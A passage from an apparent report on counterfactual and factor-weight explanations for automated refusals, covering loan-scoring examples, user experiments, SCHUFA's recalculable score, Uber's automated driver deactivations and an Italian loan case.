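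One example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to submit a photograph for a Dutch railway card. In it, a program accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the background is somewhat lighter than the person, the program should advise lightening it further, and if it is somewhat darker, darkening it further. Somewhere in between, the advice must switch, so two almost identical photographs get opposite instructions. Advice that changed gradually would have to pass through "change nothing", which would leave the photograph rejected. The problem disappears if the program may list both options, or if the model is linear.

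But each extra counterfactual reveals more of the model. If the refused applicant knows that the rule is linear, they can work out the whole boundary between approval and refusal from their three counterfactuals, because 20,000 euros, 10 percentage points and 4 years are each worth the same 40 points. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist such openness if they worry about trade secrets or about applicants gaming the model.

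A lender that gives only one counterfactual can steer applicants without saying anything false. A bank that earns money from debt consolidation could use the ratio range of 80, so that the closest change is to debt. A bank that wanted to discourage the applicant could use the range of 40 and recommend an income of 50,000. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that picks a counterfactual leading to the most profitable interest rate.

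Fokkema and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-hoc methods hid a model's bias. A dishonest developer can cause this by having the system recognise the artificial cases that such methods send it and apply a harmless rule to them. An auditor who tests a counterfactual therefore needs to run it through the system that handles real applications.

### When the model changes

Suppose the applicant spends a year reducing the debt ratio to 30. With 3 years in the job, the score is now 370. Meanwhile, a recession has led the lender to raise the pass mark to 380, so it refuses again.

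Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain their scoring models. The explanations may contribute to this, because if many applicants follow the same advice, the data change and the next model will be different. A minimal counterfactual is especially fragile because it only just reaches the pass mark. A larger change would remain sufficient after more revisions but would require more from the applicant, possibly more than necessary.

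Wachter and colleagues propose treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would keep the applicant's effort from being wasted, but the lender would have to make some loans that its new model predicts will fail. An expiry date on the promise would limit the number of such loans.

### Why weights and counterfactuals name different factors

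A weight measures how far a factor moved the score from a baseline, while a counterfactual gives a change that would reverse the decision. In the loan example, years in the job has the heaviest weight when the baseline is the best possible applicant, but the closest counterfactual, with a ratio range of 80, is a change in debt. When the baseline is the just-approved applicant, income counts slightly in favour of approval, yet raising it to 50,000 would still reverse the decision.

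Barocas and colleagues trace the difference between principal reasons and counterfactuals to two ideas of what a person is owed. Principal reasons are meant to explain what the lender held against an applicant, so they may need to include a factor that the applicant can't change. A counterfactual may leave out such a factor, because it is meant to show the applicant what to do next and is found by searching for an easy change. In one of Wachter and colleagues' tests on the law school data, the counterfactuals for two Black students required them to be white, while those for three white students did not mention race. A white student who saw only their own counterfactual would have had no reason to suspect that the model used race.

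Cheon and colleagues measured how often changing a heavily weighted factor would help an applicant. They trained credit models on three public datasets and listed the four factors with the largest weights for each refused applicant, as a US lender might. They then tried every permitted change to each factor on its own. A factor's *responsiveness score* is the share of those changes that led to approval.

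On one dataset of 5,842 people, with logistic regression, 77.3 percent of the lists from SHAP contained no factor that could reverse the refusal by itself. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's, did worse, at 92.7 percent. Excluding factors that nobody can change lowered the SHAP figure only to 70.3 percent.

On the same data, 22.2 percent of the people refused had no recourse, and another 36.8 percent needed to change at least two factors, so no list could have named a sufficient single change for either group. Of the 41.0 percent who could succeed with one change, SHAP named a useful factor for a little over half. The share of SHAP lists without a useful factor was 46.8 percent on the largest dataset and 100 percent on the smallest.

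An explanation that names the right factor may still need to give a number and a direction. In a further test, one applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent but not at 55. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval only by earning at least 581 less.

### The hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals both depend on assumptions that their supporters rarely defend. Two of these assumptions have already failed in the loan example: that a change in a value corresponds to an action, and that the training data can put different factors on a common scale. Barocas and colleagues also object to treating the loan as separate from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance won't stay in their current job to gain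 points for time employed there. An applicant who hears only about income and debt may change jobs without knowing they will lose points.

Their last assumption is that the model is stable and has only two outcomes, and that moving a factor in the recommended direction always helps. But lenders, for example, also set interest rates, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may be no use to someone who wants a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a lower income would ever improve an applicant's result in a real credit model. It did for some applicants in Cheon and colleagues' research model, though a lender can rule out such patterns during training.

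Developers can respond to most of these objections by adding constraints, asking applicants which changes they find hard, and offering several counterfactuals or an interactive tool. Barocas and colleagues answer that applicants may be unable to list everything that matters to them, and that a lender trying to find out for itself would need to know about illness, children and plans to study. They call this an autonomy paradox because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

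An interactive tool largely avoids the paradox because applicants can keep their reasons to themselves, but it reveals more of the model. How much that matters depends on the factors. A borrower who learns how many points debt takes off their score can respond by paying off debt, which the lender wants, or by moving a loan into a relative's name, which makes repayment no more likely.

Barocas and colleagues demand that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. Lenders could do this easily by using the `method` field in the schema at the end of the previous section to name the baseline for each weight and the scale for each counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues also suggest a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, and research into what refused applicants did before they eventually succeeded.

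### Whether the decision was wrong

All these calculations describe what the model does, but an applicant may want to know whether it was right. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, discussed in the section on the law, common explanation methods can reveal an error near the applicant's case, but not whether this refusal was a mistake.

They prove this even for conditions that favour the methods. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chance of approval, when most people would expect the opposite. If the expectation is correct and LIME's simple model fits well enough, the model being explained must have made a wrong estimate for some similar application, though its decisions may all be correct. Most models make such errors. Expectations can also be mistaken. Someone may expect similar people to get the same decision, but a 17-year-old cannot legally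 sign the contract, even if they are otherwise almost identical to an 18-year-old who can.

The proposal for using disagreement between models is more precise. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 equally good models from the same data, and 70 of them would refuse this applicant while 30 would approve. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on the correct decision, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this person. But the lender could fairly object that this figure describes its way of picking a model, not the probability that this particular refusal was a mistake.

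One recommendation for dealing with mistakes in the data is to let applicants run the model on a limited set of other inputs. An applicant who can prove that their true debt ratio was 28, and show that the model approves at 28, has a strong case, because the lender could reject it only by questioning its own model. Interpreting weights or a counterfactual takes more skill. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites Grote and Paulo's (2025) argument that it requires both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which lenders cannot assume that applicants have.

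## Experiments with people on what a counterfactual adds

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. In experiments, people usually like counterfactuals, but those who get one often understand the decision no better than those who get a list of factors. Few experiments have tested whether counterfactuals help anyone contest a decision. In the most direct test of whether they help people get a better result, a plain list of reasons worked about as well as a counterfactual, and sometimes better.

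Developers have long neglected to test counterfactual explanations with people. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods in 2021 and found user tests for only 21 percent of them. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a figure of 7 percent from a 2023 paper, which may have counted differently. By 2025 there were more than 350 methods, according to Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. The tests have become more demanding, and several now compare counterfactuals with other explanations, or one form of counterfactual with another. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals to compare with the formulas developers use to judge them.

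### Understanding the decision

An experimenter can ask people whether they understand a decision or set them questions that have right answers, and the two methods can give very different results. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that researchers also use words such as "understandability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Two studies that report better understanding may therefore have measured different things.

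John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, measured both. In the experiment, 400 French adults imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. They were randomly assigned to four groups of 100. One group got no explanation, one got a points scorecard, one got Shapley values, and one got two counterfactuals, one about the size of the loan and one about its length. Participants rated their own understanding and abilities from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each. The test scores below are the average number of right answers out of two.

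| Measure | No explanation | Scorecard | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says they understand the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knows which way a factor counted | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Says they could change the application to get the loan | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Picks a change that would help | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Says they could predict the result of another application | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
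| Predicts the effect of other changes | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Counterfactuals did not significantly improve understanding on either measure. They more than doubled the score for picking a helpful change, but people still got nearly half of those questions wrong, even though the counterfactuals were about the same two factors.

The last two rows are evidence of false confidence. People given counterfactuals felt better able to predict other results than people given no explanation, but predicted them less accurately. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from the other factors. Each difference has a p-value of 0.02, which is not very strong evidence in a table with 18 such comparisons. Anyone who relied on common sense would also have done badly, because the algorithm was set up so that asking for 3,500 euros instead of 1,500 improved the applicant's chances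 and having life insurance reduced them.

Shapley values gave people a different kind of false confidence. People who saw them were significantly more likely to think they could get the loan by changing the application, but were hardly better at picking a helpful change. The scorecard beat the counterfactuals on five of the six measures and was practically equal on the other. This favours showing applicants the actual rule when it is as simple as the one in the loan example.

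Psychologists have compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations, such as "the lender refused because your debt is high". Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 people, using decisions about drink-driving and chemical safety. Participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but they predicted the system's decisions no more accurately with counterfactuals. When participants made the decisions themselves, counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

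Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) used an imaginary app that judged whether someone who had been drinking could drive. In their first study, with 127 people, participants predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but no more accurately than with causal explanations. They were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted the app more. Their predictions were also more accurate when an explanation used categories instead of numbers. All three factors in the loan record are numbers, so its explanation may help people less than one that used categories.

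In a more recent study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people evaluated loan applications with help from an AI system. Those who saw counterfactuals understood the explanation less well than those who saw explanations based on factors (z = −3.018, p = 0.015). They also understood the information about the AI less well than people who saw its output without an explanation (z = −2.88, p = 0.039).

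#### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual can give a range, such as "a debt ratio of 30 or less", so readers know that a ratio below 30 would also bring approval.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this on 252 people playing loan applicants. Half saw ranges and half saw single values, shown as numbers, sentences or pictures. Ranges significantly improved people's scores on twelve test questions, their confidence and their ratings of their own understanding. The format affected how long people took but not how well they understood. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it shows that ranges are better than single values but not how much either improves on no explanation. People who thought they understood also tended to score higher, which is more reassuring than John-Mathews's result.

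Röber and colleagues gave 236 crowd workers an AI system's estimates of Dutch house prices and asked them to estimate each house's true price. One group got no explanation. The others got factor weights from SHAP, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI's estimate to fall by 50,000 euros. Only counterfactuals with ranges significantly reduced people's errors, by 0.16 standard deviations on the transformed scale used in the analysis. The reduction was 0.12 for single values (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for factor weights (p = 0.163).

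The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so Röber and colleagues' claim that this clearly establishes the superiority of ranges is too strong. Guessing a house price is also an indirect measure of understanding the AI. When people had to predict the AI's own estimate for a new house, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

Ranges also made people more willing to let the AI estimate a price for them. In the fitted statistical model, showing ranges multiplied the odds of doing so by about 54 compared with no explanation. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten facts about a house. Relying on the AI was reasonable because it was usually more accurate than the participants. The experimenters did not vary its accuracy, so the results don't show whether ranges would also lead people to trust an inaccurate AI.

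#### "Even if" explanations

An explanation can also describe a change that would not have been enough to alter the decision. The refused applicant might be told, "The lender would have refused you even if your income had been 40,000 euros." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) compared explanations of this kind with longer ones that also named a second factor that helped to explain the result. Each participant chose the more useful explanation in 32 loan scenarios. They preferred the longer one 80 percent of the time for refusals and 69 percent for approvals. The experiment measured only preference, so the longer explanations may not have taught people more about the model.

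### Contesting the decision

Most experiments related to contesting a decision measure whether people think the decision is fair. This is a poor substitute because an explanation that makes a wrong decision seem fair may discourage the applicant from objecting.

In 2018, Binns and colleagues used several imaginary decisions to test how different explanations affect people's sense of justice. Counterfactuals led to higher ratings, according to VanNostrand and colleagues' summary, but the type of decision mattered more. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when the same person saw several styles, whereas a real applicant normally sees only one.

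In an experiment with 267 people, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) varied the explanation for a loan decision, the human oversight of it and the option to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either. A decision record contains the explanation but no appeal instructions.

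Dodge and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing whether people can spot a problem. More than 160 crowd workers judged the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Some explanations were better at exposing unfairness throughout the model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. An applicant who gets only one kind of explanation could therefore miss a problem that another kind would reveal.

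Other research suggests explanations can hide problems. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw the importance of each factor predicted a model's behaviour better but were worse at noticing its mistakes. Röber and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which explanations showed gender bias. Participants who knew little about gender stereotypes were more likely to trust the biased system, perhaps because it at least seemed open about how it worked.

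*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) argues that the usual user tests make this worse, because developers who choose explanations by how well users respond will tend to pick those that cause few complaints. The paper reports an experiment that supports this and proposes testing explanations for "denunciatory power", meaning how well they help people denounce an unethical decision. In 2021, John-Mathews was planning such a test, in which 400 people would see an algorithm refuse credit simply because the applicant was a woman.

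A counterfactual that advises people how to succeed next time can also affect whether they accept a refusal. In an experiment on car loans with 534 people, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2025) first asked whether participants accepted the AI's decision, and then gave them a counterfactual. Those who had rejected the decision found the advice less reasonable and harder to follow. But people's attitudes improved when they thought the advice explained the criteria or offered a realistic plan. That is a good result if the refusal was correct, but if it was a mistake, the advice may have persuaded someone to work towards a loan they should already have had.

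*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives a reason to expect counterfactuals to help people less with contesting a decision than with reapplying. A lender and an applicant may both gain from a successful new application, but their interests conflict when the applicant disputes the old decision. The most useful counterfactual also depends on what went wrong. An applicant whose debt ratio was recorded wrongly needs to know that a lower ratio would have led to approval, but that counterfactual does not help an applicant whose job starting date was recorded wrongly.

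None of these experiments gave people a file with a wrong value and counted how many found the error. Such a test would be fairly easy to run and would show whether the counterfactual helps people find errors or the listed values are enough.

### Changing the outcome

Upadhyay and colleagues tested counterfactuals on a task that resembles reapplying for a loan. Participants acted as career counsellors for college students who had failed to get an internship. They read a rejection letter containing an explanation and chose courses for the student to take before applying again. The student had to succeed and to finish the courses in as few semesters as possible. The participants had a timetable of courses, but the system that wrote the explanations did not. The courses it suggested fitted the timetable well in some cases and caused a delay in others.

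In the first experiment, the letter contained either a counterfactual or a list of reason codes for the factors that had counted most. Success rates were similar. When the suggested courses did not fit the timetable, people given counterfactuals made plans that took longer. Most of them said they had focused on getting the student accepted, whereas people given reason codes more often considered speed as well.

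The second experiment added the size of each factor's effect to the list. This did not significantly improve results, which counts against the idea that applicants need the factors' weights as well as their names. In the third experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals were more successful than those with reason codes, but their plans still took longer when the timetable was unfavourable. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though the codes often worked as well or better.

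The timetable stands for anything the lender doesn't know, such as childcare that keeps an applicant from working extra shifts. In Upadhyay and colleagues' example, this applicant could instead use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but they wouldn't learn of that option from a counterfactual about income.

John-Mathews found the opposite for factor weights, which were much less helpful than counterfactuals when people had to pick a useful change. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the internship task, the student clearly needed more courses, so the name of a subject was enough. In John-Mathews's experiment, a larger loan improved the applicant's chances, which people would be unlikely to guess from a list of factors. This suggests that a list of factors should show which direction of change would help, unless that is obvious.

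#### Learning by trying

Kuhl and colleagues studied what people learn from counterfactuals when they can act on them repeatedly. In their Alien Zoo game, players choose plants to feed a group of aliens, and a model determines whether the group grows or shrinks. The game then shows what another choice of food would have done. VanNostrand and colleagues report that players learned faster from counterfactuals closest to their own choices than from ones designed to be more plausible.

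*For Better or Worse* (2023) used the game with 161 people to compare counterfactuals describing a better result with ones describing a worse result. Players did best when they saw how to get a better result, and afterwards they knew more about the system than players who saw only worse results. This supports the usual loan counterfactual, which describes an approval. But a player can change the aliens' food freely and see the result immediately, while a loan applicant may spend a year reducing debt and get only one answer.

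#### Whether people want the smallest change

Most search methods assume that people prefer the smallest change. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) found no correlation between the size of the change and whether its 362 participants accepted the advice. They were most willing to act when the change was as small as possible, but size made no difference among larger changes.

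*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81 percent of cases. The researchers then gave 41 people realistic credit scenarios over two days and used the results to build a model of how people choose. The model predicted their favourites 84.37 percent of the time, but it still needs to be tested on other people and other decisions.

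One response is to ask applicants what they can change. *GAM Coach* (2023) did this with an interactive tool, which 41 American crowd workers tried on data from a real lending website. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users preferred personalised plans to generic ones. But *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) quotes a remark from the *GAM Coach* study that the freedom to experiment sometimes confused users with "counterintuitive recourse plans".

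Budde and colleagues also summarise research on how to ask people for their preferences. In a study by Koh and colleagues, letting people rule out a change or set limits on it reduced their frustration, while asking them to set priorities made the task more demanding. In a study by Uth and colleagues, people were more satisfied when they could express preferences, but following those preferences did not consistently improve their reactions. Simply being heard can make a process seem fairer, so higher satisfaction does not prove that the advice improved.

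Personal limits can also leave a person with no usable advice. Budde and colleagues simulated loan applicants and searched for a plan that would get each of them approved. A thorough search found a plan for 95.9 percent of applicants when they could change any of four factors, but for only 63.7 percent when each applicant had ruled out a random selection of those factors. Budde and colleagues warn that people may get the blame for failing to reverse a refusal that they never had a realistic way to reverse. A lender that offers everybody a counterfactual could make this worse by implying that everybody had a chance.

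#### Advice that stops working

An applicant who follows the advice may still fail because others are competing for the same places. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated many applicants who compete for limited places and reapply over time. Acting on a counterfactual reliably led to success only under very specific conditions. The loan example would have the same problem if the lender could fund only the top 100 applicants, because each applicant who improved would raise the score the others needed.

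The applicant's own circumstances change too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes someone who takes two years to make the recommended change and assumes the counterfactual still holds. If the model uses age, being two years older may itself change the result.

### Imagined refusals

Nearly all of these experiments used imagined refusals, and some did not involve a refused person. Röber and colleagues' participants estimated house prices, and Upadhyay and colleagues' participants planned for somebody else. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) asked people to imagine being loan applicants and measured whether they thought they could act on an explanation. It acknowledges that their answers may not match what they could actually do.

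*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) noted that research on recourse still lacked tests on real users. It attributed this to the difficulty of creating a realistic situation in which someone feels that a machine has treated them unfairly in a matter that affects their life. None of the later experiments described here followed refused applicants to see whether they acted on a counterfactual, reapplied and got the loan. The two-day credit study and the Alien Zoo come closest, but their participants did not have to pay off a debt or change jobs.

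Imagined refusals could bias the results either way. Real applicants know their own finances and have a strong reason to read the letter carefully, so they may understand more than crowd workers. They may also be upset, short of money or unwilling to trust the lender, and so less likely to act on its advice. A lender could measure the effect on real applicants by randomly giving some refused applicants a counterfactual and others only the principal reasons, then comparing how many reapplied, how long they took and how many succeeded.

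### Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. It cites an analysis of 370 studies in which people made decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

Their method needs a set of possible actions, a fact that the person doesn't know when choosing, and a score for each combination of action and fact. Suppose 100 refused applicants must each choose between reducing debt and earning more. Reducing debt will work for 60 of them and earning more for the other 40. A choice that works scores 1 and one that doesn't scores 0. Suppose also that 70 applicants choose correctly without an explanation and 85 do with a counterfactual.

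| Quantity | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Best average score if everybody gets the same advice | 0.60 |
| Benchmark | Best average score with perfect use of each applicant's data | 1.00 |
| Theoretic value | Benchmark minus baseline | 0.40 |
| Human-complementary value | Benchmark minus the best score achievable from people's unaided choices | 0.30 |
| Behavioural value | People's score with the explanation minus their score without it | 0.15 |

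The counterfactual therefore provides half of the remaining possible improvement. A researcher can estimate every quantity except the last before showing anyone an explanation. If the human-complementary value is close to zero, people already use almost all the relevant information, and even a perfect explanation could hardly help.

Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person would gain nothing from an explanation calculated from the input data and the prediction, because it adds no information to them. Explanations help only because real people miss some of the information in front of them. The proof doesn't justify withholding counterfactuals from applicants, because it assumes someone who already knows how the data relate to the outcome. An applicant usually doesn't know the lender's rule and learns part of it from the counterfactual.

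Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews improved it by 8. Highlighting random words improved it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so most of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, and Guo and colleagues' calculations suggest there was little room for improvement.

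They also calculated the value of four kinds of explanation for deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. Perfect use of the patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline. The counterfactual explanation was the most similar patient for whom the model had made the opposite prediction. On its own, it was more informative than SHAP or LIME, but no explanation added much to the doctors' decisions. The researchers had simulated these decisions by applying rules to radiology reports.

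None of these examples concerns a person affected by a decision, but the method would suit Upadhyay and colleagues' internship task, where a student who gets accepted sooner would score higher. Scoring a loan applicant's choices is harder because the score should include how much of a burden each change is for the applicant, and Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender can't know this. When the right score is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under many different scoring rules and looking at the worst case.

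## What people refused by systems in use are told

Evidence about real refusals comes from companies' own pages, complaints to consumer advisers and regulators' decisions, and it shows that what people learn varies widely. Germans can now recalculate their main credit score by adding up points. The Dutch regulator found that Uber drivers who lost their accounts got too little information to challenge the decision. An Italian bank described a procedure in which refused applicants learn only the outcome.

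### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The German credit agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. SCHUFA says its older scores placed each person in a statistical group with people who had similar data in the past. These scores used about 250 data attributes, according to a law firm's client alert published by Mondaq. Consumers saw a general score, while lenders used separate scores specific to their industries. An accurate explanation of the consumer's score might therefore not explain the score the bank saw.

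On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced this system with one that awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999. According to SCHUFA, people and companies now see the same score. Courts had been pressing the agency. Besides the Court of Justice judgments described earlier, a German administrative court ordered it in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, the trade publication PPC Land reports. Anyone can now use a free account to look up their data and score, after identifying themselves with an electronic identity card or a PIN sent by post.

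Three of the twelve criteria work like this:

| Criterion | Most points | Fewer points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 if there are none | 100 just after settling one, 135 after a year, 152 after two years |
| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 117 if there are none | 0 for three or more, counting any within 28 days as one |
| Identity check | 38 if a company has checked the person's identity | 0 if not |

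The points for inquiries and identity checks come from SCHUFA's pages on each, and the points for defaults come from Mondaq. Someone with an unsettled default gets no score. That may be why the scale starts at 100, which would be the score of a person who has just settled a default and gets no points on the other criteria.

SCHUFA's own pages are a better source for recalculating a score than second-hand lists of the criteria, which disagree. Mondaq's list includes the consumer's age and omits the identity check. The consumer guide Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA says age does not count. But Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists criteria that include time at the current address and the age of the oldest bank account and credit card. Older people will tend to do better on these even if age itself earns no points.

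### What a recalculable score makes unnecessary

A hypothetical consumer settled a default last month, made three card inquiries several months apart, and has no identity check on file. Compared with the maximum, the default lowers the score by 164 points, the inquiries by 117 and the missing check by 38. An identity check would add 38 points, though perhaps only at the next quarterly update. A year without inquiries would add 117 points, and by then the deduction for the default would be 35 points smaller.

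The consumer has just worked out three factor weights and three counterfactuals without help. SCHUFA does not need SHAP or a language model to name the main factors, and it cannot steer people by choosing which counterfactual they see. The consumer can check that the weights are faithful using only addition. John-Mathews's results for a scorecard are encouraging, although a table of twelve criteria may be harder to use.

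The bank still needs to explain its decision because, according to SCHUFA, the score is one part of the data banks use in a credit check. A consumer who knows how to gain 155 points doesn't know whether that would be enough, or whether the bank refused for a reason outside the score. Only the bank can tell them its pass mark and its other reasons.

SCHUFA calls its score the world's first completely transparent one, and this is a fair description of the arithmetic. But showing consumers the points doesn't by itself explain why each factor is worth that many, or let them check whether three card inquiries really make somebody 117 points riskier.

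### Complaints about the new score

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, analysed cases that people brought to its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. The advisers had written up especially striking cases, so *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) warns that the cases don't show how common the problems are.

Some people's ratings had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" although nothing in their finances had changed. The points table explains the new score but not the drop, which also depends on the old method, and SCHUFA says that the old and new scores are not comparable. One man with more than 300,000 euros in cash and no debts felt that his score of 695 had harmed him. His case is easier to explain, because none of the published lists of criteria includes savings.

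Others asked SCHUFA for reasons and got general remarks about the procedure. One person wrote in early April and had heard nothing by 3 May. SCHUFA told another that the score was correct and could not change. A third wanted to correct the recorded length of time at an address. SCHUFA would do so only if given an official certificate, which costs money, and did not say where its figure came from. This last complaint is the most troubling, because recalculating a score from a wrong value gives the wrong score again.

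Many of the quoted complaints come from people who knew what had counted against them. They objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper provider, or asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A 22-year-old complained of a poor rating for having a short history, and another consumer objected to needing to have held a credit card for more than 15 years, which is impossible for anyone aged 22. These people have a faithful explanation but want a justification, which Górski argues lenders should provide.

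vzbv does not report how many of the complainants had opened the free account. One of them, who could not see which factors had changed the score, complained on 18 March, the day after the reform. Some of the confusion may therefore have come from the changeover or from not having seen the points. A new section of German data protection law on scoring takes effect in November 2026, but vzbv still asks how consumers will find out what a score did to a particular application for a loan or a phone contract.

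### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing the drivers adequately. Uber is appealing the decision. The case began in France, where a human rights organisation complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers. It reached the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

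According to CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), the system suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for poor customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. Reuters reviewed the authority's decision, and its report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking needless detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

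Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers needed an explanation.

A spokesman for the authority said that these drivers got too little information about the reasons to understand or challenge the deactivations, as Newman (2026) reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*. PPC Land adds that Uber had not adequately informed them that it was using automated decisions. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that the deactivations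 came without warning. But the authority's announcement does not include Uber's notices to the drivers, as the company Kaamel points out in *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Uber gave no reasons, vague reasons or wrong ones.

In an earlier decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), the same authority objected that Uber offered its guidance notes to drivers only in English and answered their requests for their data in a form that was not easily accessible.

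In an older case, a London driver lost his account after Uber said its system had detected "irregular trips associated with fraudulent activities", according to the drivers' union quoted in ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. The drivers in that case denied fraud, and the union said Uber had shown them no evidence and allowed no appeal. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros to dismissed drivers over a lack of transparency, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Netherlands* (2023).

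In a decision record, "irregular trips" would be a factor name with no value. A driver accused of needless detours needs to know which trips the system flagged before he can show that a road was closed. A counterfactual would not help him, because "You would have kept your account without the irregular trips" only repeats the accusation. A counterfactual would be more useful to a driver with low ratings, who could learn what average rating he needed, although he cannot make customers rate him higher.

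An EU directive on platform work will require a human to take such decisions and the platform to state its reasons. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A driver who asks for a review should normally get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. The French drivers' complaint reached CNIL in 2020, six years before the fine.

### A refused loan in Italy

SCHUFA's customers and Uber's drivers at least knew which company to ask. That was harder to tell in the case of a loan refusal about which the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, adopted two decisions on 7 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill describes the decisions in *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), a note for the research publication Contestability.

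The applicant worked for Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, and applied through a portal for a loan sold under its BancoPosta brand. The lender was Deutsche Bank. According to the bank, Poste gives applicants only the final outcome, and the two companies keep the creditworthiness analysis between themselves. The bank can type its reasons into a free-text field on a shared platform so that Poste can explain the refusal.

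In this case the field contained a written reason, with details from a credit information system, a shared database of people's borrowing. The applicant complained that the bank had entered her existing commitments and net income, and that her colleagues at Poste who handled loan files could read them.

The Garante fined Poste 48,000 euros and the bank 33,000 because neither one's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of her data. It did not find that any part of the decision was automated, and did not judge whether she got adequate reasons. The parties mentioned "pre-scoring" codes and a score based on Poste's account data, but the Garante made no finding about them. The case provides evidence about who holds the record of a refusal, but hardly any about automated explanations.

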